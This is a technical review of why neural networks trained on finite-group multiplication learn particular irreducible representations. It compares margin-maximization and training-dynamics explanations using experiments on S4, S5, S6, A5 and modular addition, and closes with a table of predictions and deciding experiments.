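As in the margin argument, the squared terms drop out, leaving each neuron with the average of u(a)v(b)w(ab) over all input pairs, without the constant part of w. The paper calls this average the neuron's energy and proves that gradient flow on the approximate loss follows the energy's path of steepest ascent. For real irreps, the energy equals the sum of tr(αβγᵀ)/d² over the non-trivial irreps, where α, β and γ are the coefficient matrices of u, v and w.

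### Why mixtures do not last

The main theorem states that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up with one non-trivial irrep and its conjugate. It also states that the neuron's three coefficient matrices have rank one and that each is a positive multiple of the product of the other two, in the appropriate order. The paper states this for every finite group, but the rank-one part cannot hold for quaternionic irreps.

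The proof classifies all the points where the energy's gradient is zero and shows that a random start almost never leads to the wrong kind. Most of the wrong points are mixtures. Suppose that u, v and w each have two rank-one components, with lengths s₁ and s₂, and that a neuron consisting only of the first or second component would have energy c₁ or c₂. If the components line up across the three vectors, the energy is

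c₁s₁³ + c₂s₂³, with s₁² + s₂² = 1.

Gradient flow increases the ratio s₁/s₂ when c₁s₁ is larger than c₂s₂, and decreases it when c₁s₁ is smaller. The ratio stays constant only when the two products are equal, and any imbalance grows until only one component is left. This happens whether the components come from different irreps or the same one, so the same instability produces both the single irrep and the rank-one matrices.

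Such a resting point is a strict saddle, meaning the energy curves upward in at least one direction. Some starting points lead exactly to a saddle, but near the saddle they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. The paper adapts a known result about gradient descent to show that all such starting points together have zero volume.

A different argument rules out resting points with negative energy. For each irrep, the differences between the squared sizes of the three coefficient matrices are all multiplied by the same factor, which grows while the energy is negative. The differences cannot grow forever on a unit sphere, so a neuron could end with negative energy only if they were all zero at the start, which has probability zero.

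### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time on the approximate loss. The paper also bounds the distance between the training path on this loss and the path on the true cross-entropy loss. This bound grows exponentially with time, but for any fixed training time, a small enough scale keeps the two paths close. The theorem does not describe training once the logits are no longer small. It also does not cover held-out data, because the network is trained on every input pair. The paper leaves grokking as an open problem.

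For the second stage, the paper gives all neurons one shared scale. It proves that this scale grows at least logarithmically with time and that the loss tends to zero, provided the infinitely wide network already gives the right answer the highest logit on every input. The paper proves this condition for commutative groups in which no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate, and relies on experiments for other groups.

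The paper calls the second stage "margin maximization", but a shared scale multiplies every logit by the same number, so the raw margin grows while the normalized margin stays the same. Separate scales could change the normalized margin by changing the balance between irreps.

### Experiments on a group of 21 elements

The main experiments use the group C₇⋊C₃, whose elements are pairs (a, b) with a taken modulo 7 and b modulo 3. The product of (a, b) and (a′, b′) is (a + 2ᵇa′, b + b′), so b determines how many times to double a′. The non-trivial irreps are a conjugate pair of dimension 1 and a conjugate pair of dimension 3.

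After the first stage, the 20 strongest neurons each had nearly all their weight in one conjugate pair. The network reached perfect accuracy, and the similarity between each coefficient matrix and the product of the other two approached 1. Each matrix's second-largest singular value fell toward zero relative to its largest, as it should if the matrices become rank-one. The loss barely moved during the first stage and dropped rapidly in the second. The scales grew logarithmically whether the neurons shared one scale or each had its own.

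These results confirm the theorem under the conditions it assumes, but they do not show what happens in ordinary training, where the directions and lengths of the weights change together.

### Which irrep a neuron ends up with

Lower-dimensional irreps can reach a higher energy. If u has length 1 and uses one real irrep, then (|G|/d)‖α‖² = 1, so ‖α‖ = √(d/|G|), and the same is true of β and γ. The energy is therefore at most

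‖α‖‖β‖‖γ‖/d² = (d/|G|)^1.5/d² = 1/(√d·|G|^1.5).

For a complex irrep and its conjugate, 2d replaces d. The paper states this bound correctly but then summarizes it as proportional to d^−1.5. The exponent should be −0.5, and the error comes from omitting a factor of d in the definition of the energy. *Sequential Group Composition* derives the same dependence on d for two inputs.

In wide networks trained on S4, the share of neurons that learned an irrep tended to rise with its dimension, although the preceding argument might suggest that most neurons would learn small irreps. The paper attributes this to the initial weights. An irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the |G| coordinates of a random vector, so the larger irreps start with most of the vector's length.

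| Irreps of S4 | Highest energy, relative to sign | Share of non-trivial squared length at the start | Share of cubed norm at the maximum margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sign | 1 | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| dimension 2 | 0.707 | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| dimension 3 (both) | 0.577 | 78.3% | 82.4% |

The lower maximum energy of the large irreps does not put them at a disadvantage at the start of training. The gradient on one coordinate of u is a sum of d products of coordinates of v and w, divided by √d. With random weights, the sum is typically of size proportional to √d, so the gradient on each coordinate is about equally strong for every irrep. Larger irreps have more coordinates, so they are more likely to produce a strong component.

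This argument does not predict exact shares, and the paper leaves the distribution for non-commutative groups as an open problem. Even exact predictions for S4 might not distinguish the two explanations, because the last two columns of the table are so similar. If equally long neurons matched the starting shares and their directions were evenly spread, the network would have 95% of the maximum margin.

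S6 would be a better test because its 16-dimensional irrep has 36% of the non-trivial squared length at the start of training, but a maximum-margin network does not use it.

Starting lengths do not explain which irreps appeared in the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues. In S5, the 6-dimensional irrep starts with 30% of the non-trivial squared length, yet it never appeared in their networks. The sign representation starts with only 0.8%, but 7 of the 126 active neurons in the network they studied most closely used it. Those networks had a different activation function, an embedding layer and weight decay, so the mismatch does not directly test the theory, but it limits how far the S4 result extends.

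### Why local maxima matter

Up to a constant factor, the early objective is the class-weighted margin with equal weights. Its global maximum uses only the lowest-dimensional irreps. In a permutation group, this gives sign neurons, which cannot solve the task by themselves. The training explanation works only because neurons stop at local maxima, which exist for every non-trivial irrep.

In S4, a neuron in a 3-dimensional irrep has an energy of 0.577, taking the maximum for the sign representation as 1. Moving a share q of its squared length to the sign representation changes the energy to

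0.577(1 − q)^1.5 + q^1.5.

This value falls to 0.5 at q = 25% and then rises to 1. Gradient flow never decreases it, so the neuron stays where it is.

The margin explanation uses the same cubic formula, but its certificate's class weights make all the needed irreps equally good, and the network must combine them to maximize its margin. Early in training, the irreps are not equally good, and nothing coordinates which irreps the neurons learn. The network learns a variety of irreps because its neurons start with different weights.

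### Secondary peaks in commutative groups

For commutative groups in which no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate, such as addition modulo an odd number, the paper also derives how the neurons are distributed. Relabelling the frequencies changes neither the distribution of the starting weights nor the equations of motion, so each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies. The phases are uniform around the circle and independent of the frequency.

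In a special case where the phases already line up and the input and output amplitudes match, the frequency with the largest starting amplitude dominates, and the others shrink exponentially relative to it. The paper compares this to a lottery. The resulting even spread across frequencies also satisfies the margin theorem, which requires equal totals of cubed length at every frequency, so the even spread that Morwani and colleagues observed fits both explanations.

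The logits can still differ. The paper analyzes networks that use the same weights for both inputs, so u = v. For an infinitely wide network that adds a and b, the logit of c is proportional, apart from a constant, to

2·[c = a + b] + [c = 2a] + [c = 2b],

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. For 1 + 3 modulo 5, the right answer, 4, gets 2. The answers 2 and 1, which are the doubles of the inputs, get 1 each, and the other two get 0. For 3 + 3, all three terms fall on the right answer, which gets 4.

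The secondary peaks come from the squared terms. The term u(a)² contains a wave in 2a whose phase is twice the input phase. When u = v, the output phase is also twice the input phase, so the two phases cancel and leave a cosine of 2a − c. Every neuron contributes this cosine with the same sign, so adding neurons or changing their scales cannot remove the peaks.

The network therefore does not compute the maximum-margin function, in which all wrong answers tie. The correct answer leads by as little as 1, when the inputs differ, and by as much as 4, when they are equal. The class-weighted margin, averaged over all inputs, is 2 in these units, the most that any network of the same norm can reach, so for addition modulo an odd prime the network has exactly half the maximum L2,3 margin. Each neuron has the best possible form, and the shortfall comes from how the neurons combine.

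When the two inputs have separate weights, the phase that remains in the squared terms is the difference between the two input phases. If these phases are independent and uniform, the secondary peaks average to zero, and an infinitely wide network gives every wrong answer the same logit.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports independent, uniform phases in a network of 1,024 neurons trained on a group equivalent to addition modulo 15. It describes the secondary peaks as a general feature of such networks, but its proof covers only shared weights. Training dynamics can therefore lead to the maximum-margin function in one architecture but not in another.

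### The order in which networks learn irreps

*Sequential Group Composition* studies networks that receive k group elements and must output their product. The neurons raise their input to the kth power, the loss is the squared error, and the starting weights are vanishingly small. The neurons' lengths can grow, unlike in the two-stage analysis.

At first all neurons are dormant, with almost no effect on the output, and each one turns toward the direction that best matches the remaining error. Some then grow quickly and reduce the error, and the process repeats. The loss falls in steps, and the network learns one irrep, with its conjugate, in each step. With one-hot inputs, the next irrep is the remaining one with the highest value of

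1/(Cd)^((k−1)/2),

where C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one. Small irreps therefore come first. In S3, the sign representation's score is only 1.4 times that of the standard representation when k = 2, but 4 times when k = 5.

In experiments on S3, the delay between the two irreps grew as the sequence length k increased from 2 to 5. However, the starting weights were also much larger for longer sequences, and the learning rate doubled between k = 2 and k = 3, so sequence length may not be the only cause of the growing delay.

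The order also depends on how the network receives the group elements. An irrep's score rises with the (k + 1)th power of the size of its component in the encoding. For two inputs in S3, making the standard representation's component 13% larger than the sign representation's is enough to reverse the order. The theorem also assumes that no two irreps have the same score. One-hot inputs violate this assumption in S4, S5 and S6, where several irreps have the same dimension.

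This bias toward small irreps is consistent with the S4 result, which concerns how many neurons learn each irrep rather than which irrep comes first. The different treatment of vector length may also matter. A neuron in an irrep with a higher score grows faster when lengths can grow, but has no such advantage when every vector has length 1.

The two analyses also explain the variety of irreps differently. In the sequential analysis, the network no longer makes errors in an irrep it has learned, so the remaining dormant neurons learn other irreps. The neurons therefore affect one another through the error, an interaction that the small-logit approximation rules out. If the network is wide enough to learn every irrep, it reproduces its targets exactly. With one-hot targets, all wrong answers then get the same output, as they do at the maximum margin, although the squared error does not involve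 a margin.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives scaling laws for how features emerge in group arithmetic.

### Symmetry without training

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) derives Fourier weights from symmetry alone. It proves that if a group's action on the inputs leaves a network's output unchanged, then under certain conditions each unit's weights are an irrep, up to a linear transformation. One condition is that two sets of weights that give the same function, with units of the same size, can differ only by a unitary transformation within each unit. The theorem does not apply to group multiplication, where the output must change with the inputs. The function also does not determine the weights there, since the memorizing network computes the maximum-margin function, up to scale and a constant,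 but its weights are not sparse in irreps.

### Different stages and different limits

A defender of the margin explanation can reply that the two theories describe different parts of training. The dynamics theorem applies when the logits are close to zero, while the margin theorem applies to the global minimum of the loss as the weight penalty goes to zero, when the weights are large. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* similarly separates learning features from increasing the margin, but it freezes the features before the second stage, so later training cannot change them.

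In ordinary training, the features can keep changing after the logits grow. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong answer by its softmax probability. These weights are equal at the start but shift toward the wrong answers with the highest logits. Training can move from equal weights to the unequal ones of the maximum-margin certificate, so the early objective can turn into the late one without any change in the loss function.

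Neurons tend to keep the irrep they acquire early in training, because adding a small component of another irrep, of size ε in each of a neuron's three vectors, gives a benefit proportional to ε³ but increases the weight norm in proportion to ε². Later training can more easily change the neurons' lengths, strengthening the irreps that increase the margin and shrinking the others. If early training leaves a needed irrep without any neurons, the network may never reach the maximum margin.

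## Where trained networks match the margin predictions and where they do not

The margin theorem for groups applies to quadratic networks trained on the whole multiplication table with an L2,3 penalty. Morwani and colleagues trained such networks on S3, S4 and S5, and the results agree with the theorem. Most other experiments use different activation functions, penalties and layers, and their networks usually learn fewer irreps than the theorem requires.

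### Quadratic networks on S3, S4 and S5

| Group | Neurons in the network | Neurons the theorem requires | Strength of the L2,3 penalty | Training steps | Predicted maximum margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 | 30 | 18 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.0236 |
| S4 | 200 | 126 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.0021 |
| S5 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 | 0.00013 |

The S3 and S4 runs used gradient descent, while the S5 run used random batches of 1,000 of the 14,400 pairs. As in the modular addition runs, the learning rate started at 0.05 and doubled repeatedly, reaching 1,638.4 for S3 and S4 and 12.8 for S5.

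For all three groups, the normalized margin rose toward the predicted maximum during training. The share of a neuron's weights in its strongest irrep varied across neurons at the start, but by the end every neuron had almost all its weight in one irrep. Larger irreps had more neurons, as in the network θ* from the proof.

These results support the theorem, but they don't rule out the explanation from training dynamics. The 6-dimensional irrep of S5 accounts for 36% of the neurons in θ* and 30% of the non-trivial squared length of a random starting vector, so we should expect many 6-dimensional neurons under either explanation.

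A margin close to the maximum is also weaker evidence than it seems. A network whose irreps kept their starting shares would have 94% of the maximum margin for S3, 95% for S4 and 99% for S5. A network can also leave out some irreps and lose little margin. In S5, the four irreps of dimensions 4 and 5 can reach 97% of the maximum by themselves.

Adding up the cubed lengths of each irrep's neurons would be a sharper test. Under the theorem, these totals must be proportional to d^2.5, but Morwani and colleagues report only the number of neurons.

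### How weak the penalty must be

The link between training and the margin holds in the limit as the penalty goes to zero, so we need to know whether a penalty of 10⁻⁵ is small enough. If the penalty is on the cube of the L2,3 norm, we can answer this exactly using the certificate from the margin proof, although Morwani and colleagues do not use it this way.

The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong answer by its softmax probability. At the minimum, every irrep in use must reduce the loss by the same amount per unit of cubed norm. If the network uses all the irreps, this happens only when the probabilities of the wrong answers are proportional to the certificate's class weights. The total probability of the wrong answers is then λ/γ*, where λ is the strength of the penalty and γ* is the maximum margin.

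The logits on the wrong answers are therefore not quite equal when the penalty is finite. In S5, the certificate gives each double transposition about 20 times the weight of each 5-cycle, so the logits on the 5-cycles must be lower by ln 20, or about 3. This gap is negligible when the logits are very large. When they are smaller, the network has to create the gap by using less of the 6-dimensional irrep, because that irrep raises the logits on the 5-cycles and lowers those on the double transpositions. Once λ is above about 4 × 10⁻⁸, the best network has no neurons for the 6-dimensional irrep.

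The S5 run used a regularization strength of 10⁻⁵, but the paper's training settings do not give the power of the norm. If the norm was cubed, the 6-dimensional neurons should be absent at the global minimum, so their presence would mean that training did not reach it. If the norm was raised to the first power, the 6-dimensional irrep remains up to a strength of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the run agrees with the theory. The best networks for S3 and S4 keep every irrep with either power.

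Modular addition does not have this problem because its certificate weights all wrong answers equally. With a cubed penalty, the minimizer is therefore a scaled maximum-margin network at any penalty strength that does not shrink the weights to zero.

### Training on part of the table

Morwani and colleagues trained on every pair, so they did not test the theorem with held-out data. They also did not train on A5 or S6, where the maximum-margin network leaves out some irreps.

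With partial data, the margin counts only the training pairs, which helps the memorizing network. It uses two neurons for each pair it stores, so halving the number of pairs doubles its normalized margin. The network that is best on the full table has the same margin on any subset. The memorizing network overtakes it when the training fraction falls below

1/(V√|G|),

where V is the value of the linear program for the group. The threshold is 20% for S5, 25% for A5 and 10% for S6.

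Below the threshold, margin maximization cannot explain why a quadratic network would learn the full-table solution. Above it, that solution has a larger margin than the memorizing network, though another network might have a larger margin than either. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. trained on 40% of the pairs, and at that fraction the full-table solution for S5 has twice the margin of the memorizing network. But their networks used ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, so the threshold may differ for them.

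### Which irreps appear

The clearest mismatch is in which irreps the networks use. For S5, the theorem requires all six non-trivial irreps, but most of the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues used only two, and which two varied with the random seed. None used the 6-dimensional irrep, which should account for a third of the cubed norm according to the theorem.

A quadratic network with only the two most common irreps, sign and standard, can reach 78% of the maximum L2,3 margin, so a small training error can't explain a difference this large.

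For A5, the predicted set contains both 3-dimensional irreps and the 4-dimensional one, but not the 5-dimensional one. Five of the eight recorded networks left out the 5-dimensional irrep, but some of them also left out one of the predicted irreps. The counts imply that between one and three of the eight networks had exactly the predicted set. This is weak evidence either way, because using the 5-dimensional irrep reduces the margin only slightly.

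S6 is a better test, and its results are mixed:

- The 9- and 16-dimensional irreps should be absent, and none of the eight networks used them.
- At least one 10-dimensional irrep should be present, but none of the networks used one.
- The sign representation should be absent, but six of the eight networks used it.

The missing 10-dimensional irreps are a minor failure, since the four 5-dimensional irreps alone can reach 98% of the maximum margin. But many of the networks did not have all four. One transformer used a single 5-dimensional irrep, which can give a quadratic network at most 74% of the maximum.

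Stander and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the sign representation. All 100 networks they trained on S6 had at least two sign neurons, whereas a maximum-margin quadratic network has none.

Sign neurons can still be useful to a network with an incomplete set of irreps. If a quadratic network for S6 uses only the standard representation, the swaps, which are odd, limit its margin. Giving 4% of the cubed norm to sign neurons then raises the margin by 44%. The sign neurons could therefore result from which other irreps the networks learned. They could also be left over from early training, since S5 networks almost always learned the sign representation first.

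### What different norms favor

These ReLU networks also used ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the L2 norm. To see what difference this makes, take a quadratic network with k identical neurons of length ℓ. Each neuron's output is proportional to ℓ³, so the total output is proportional to kℓ³. If the whole network has norm 1, then

- under the L2,3 norm, kℓ³ = 1, so the total output is the same for every k;
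- under the L2 norm, kℓ² = 1, so the total output is proportional to 1/√k.

With the same total L2 norm, a hundred neurons together produce only a tenth of the output of a single neuron. Weight decay on a quadratic network therefore favors using few neurons.

The margin proof also fails under L2. Any combination of equally good neurons has a lower average margin than one of them alone, so θ* can no longer be part of a certificate pair.

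The L2 norm also changes the ranking of sets of irreps. Suppose that each irrep in use has 2d³ equally long neurons, as in θ*. If its character appears in the logits with multiplier λ, the irrep adds an amount proportional to

- d^1.5 λ to the cubed L2,3 norm,
- d² λ^(2/3) to the squared L2 norm.

With the exponent 2/3, doubling one irrep's multiplier costs less than adding a second irrep of the same dimension. This favors a few irreps with large multipliers. For S5, we can compare two quadratic networks built in this way:

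| Irreps in the network | L2,3 margin, relative to θ* | L2 margin, relative to θ* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all six (θ*) | 1 | 1 |
| sign and standard | 0.78 | 2.4 |

Replacing the L2,3 norm with the L2 norm reverses the order. The sign twist of the standard representation has a slightly larger L2 margin still, 2.5 times that of θ*. This compares only particular constructions, and the maximum L2 margin for quadratic networks is unknown. But it shows that a network with two irreps can be consistent with margin maximization under a different norm.

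This explanation does not apply directly to ReLU networks. L2 is the matched norm for a plain ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it does not favor fewer neurons there. Consistent with this, the plain ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues used every frequency for modular addition.

### The effect of an embedding layer

The ReLU networks trained on S5, A5 and S6 have an extra embedding matrix for each input, which the hidden neurons share. A neuron's output therefore depends on the product of the embedding, linear-layer and output-layer weights, and weight decay applies to each set separately.

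Suppose a network divides its weights equally among r separate directions in the embedding, each with its own group of neurons. Each direction's embedding weights shrink by a factor of √r, and each group of neurons has 1/r of the squared norm in the other two layers. Together, the r groups produce 1/√r of the output of a single direction. This is the same penalty as for quadratic neurons under L2, except that r is the number of embedding directions instead of the number of neurons.

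When a matrix is written as a product of two factors, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the factors' squared entries equals the sum of the matrix's singular values. Among matrices with the same sum of squared entries, this value is smallest when the rank is one.

An irrep of dimension d occupies between d and d² directions in the embedding, so weight decay should favor networks that use few irreps of low dimension. This might explain why trained networks use so few irreps, but no experiment has yet tested the hypothesis for S5, A5 or S6.

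Some evidence fits the hypothesis. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, each embedding had rank 17 out of a possible 120. This is 4² + 1², the number of matrix entries in the standard and sign representations. A maximum-margin network would need rank 119. For modular addition, McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a trainable embedding used fewer frequencies.

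However, the rank of 17 also shows that this network did not fully minimize rank. A ρ-set circuit with a single vector y would need only 4 directions for the standard representation, for a total rank of 5. With a rank of 17, the vectors y must span all four dimensions of the representation. Weight decay may have limited the number of irreps in this network without reducing each one to the fewest possible directions.

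AdamW is another complication because it rescales each weight's gradient but not its weight decay, so the final weights may not minimize the loss plus an L2 penalty. An experiment that adds or removes the embedding should therefore keep the optimizer, training fraction and decay strength the same.

### Transformers with weight decay

The networks in Sivasankar (2026), *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, are even further from the theorem's setting. They are two-layer transformers with 512 hidden units in each block, trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 1. The groups were S5, the symmetry group of the regular 16-gon and four commutative groups. Each group was run with 20 random seeds, and each network trained on half of the pairs.

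Sivasankar computed a profile for each hidden unit by averaging its activation over all inputs with the same answer, which gives one number per group element. By the end of training, the profiles in a layer had an average effective rank of at most 1.7 in every group, so most units had nearly the same profile. For S5, the effective rank had been 9.3 when the units first settled on a common irrep.

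A quadratic maximum-margin network cannot look like this. Its outputs must separate all the group elements equally well, so its profiles must span the space of functions on the group that average to zero, which has 119 dimensions for S5.

The 16-gon networks also gave more weight to small irreps than the margin predicts. When their units first settled on a common irrep, about 49% of the squared size of the profiles was in one-dimensional irreps, compared with 15% in untrained networks. In a maximum-margin quadratic network with equally long neurons, the share would be 13%.

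Both results are consistent with a preference for few, small irreps, but they do not show that weight decay causes this preference, because every run used the same amount. The measurements also cover only the feed-forward layer (MLP) in each transformer's first block. In a single earlier run on modular addition, removing this MLP lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. This MLP may therefore do little of the multiplication, and the components that do most of it could use other irreps.

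### Irrep selection as an open problem

In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem the question of which irreps a network learns. For a fixed finite group, a network with one hidden layer starts from Gaussian random weights and follows gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The irreps in the trained network's outputs are a random subset of the group's irreps, and Levine asks for the probability of each subset as a function of the network's width and the strength of the decay. Levine says a theorem giving these probabilities would have to explain the data in the tables of Chughtai and colleagues.

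Neither of the main explanations answers this question. The margin theorem gives the best set of irreps for one norm as the penalty goes to zero, and that set does not depend on the random seed. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies training from random weights, but without weight decay, and it leaves the distribution of irreps open for non-commutative groups. The S5 calculation for finite penalties shows how the best set can change with decay strength, but it covers only quadratic networks with an L2,3 penalty and does not show that training reaches that set.

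A solution would also need to account for width. If a complete circuit for an irrep needs more neurons than the network has, the network may have to leave that irrep out, no matter how much it would improve the margin. This may be why the 128-neuron ReLU networks lacked the 6-dimensional irrep of S5. Training wider networks with the same weight decay would show whether width or weight decay is the cause.

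### Predictions and deciding experiments

In this table, "quadratic" means a one-hidden-layer quadratic network with an L2,3 penalty, and "ReLU" means a ReLU network with embeddings and weight decay.

| Prediction | Result so far | Deciding experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The margin approaches the theorem's maximum | Matched in quadratic networks on S3, S4 and S5 | Train quadratic networks on S6, where a network with irreps in proportion to their starting weights would reach only 85% of the maximum |
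| Each neuron uses a single irrep | Matched in quadratic and ReLU networks, but training dynamics predicts it too | Start training from large weights that mix several irreps, so that the small-logit theory does not apply |
| Networks for S5 use all six non-trivial irreps | Contradicted in ReLU networks; the quadratic run appears to match | Train ReLU networks with and without embeddings, keeping the other settings the same |
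| Each irrep's share of the cubed norm is proportional to d^2.5 | Untested | Add up the cubed neuron lengths for each irrep in quadratic networks on S3, S4 and S5 |
| All wrong answers have equal logits in S5 | Untested in quadratic networks | Compare the logits of the conjugacy classes as the penalty gets weaker; the gap between 5-cycles and double transpositions should stay near 3 while all the logits grow |
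| Networks for A5 leave out the 5-dimensional irrep | Untested in quadratic networks; contradicted in three of eight ReLU networks and transformers | Train quadratic networks with a very weak penalty and measure the irrep's share of the cubed norm |
| Networks for S6 leave out the 9- and 16-dimensional irreps | Untested in quadratic networks; matched in all eight ReLU networks and transformers | Train quadratic networks wide enough to hold every irrep, with at least 16,110 neurons |
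| Networks for S6 use a 10-dimensional irrep and no sign neurons | Untested in quadratic networks; contradicted in ReLU networks | Use the same S6 runs, and check whether sign neurons shrink late in training |
| Quadratic networks use fewer neurons and irreps under L2 than under L2,3 | Untested | Train the same S5 network from the same starting weights with each penalty |
| Quadratic networks for S5 memorize when they train on less than 20% of the table | Untested | Vary the training fraction and compare the margin on the training pairs with the accuracy on the others |
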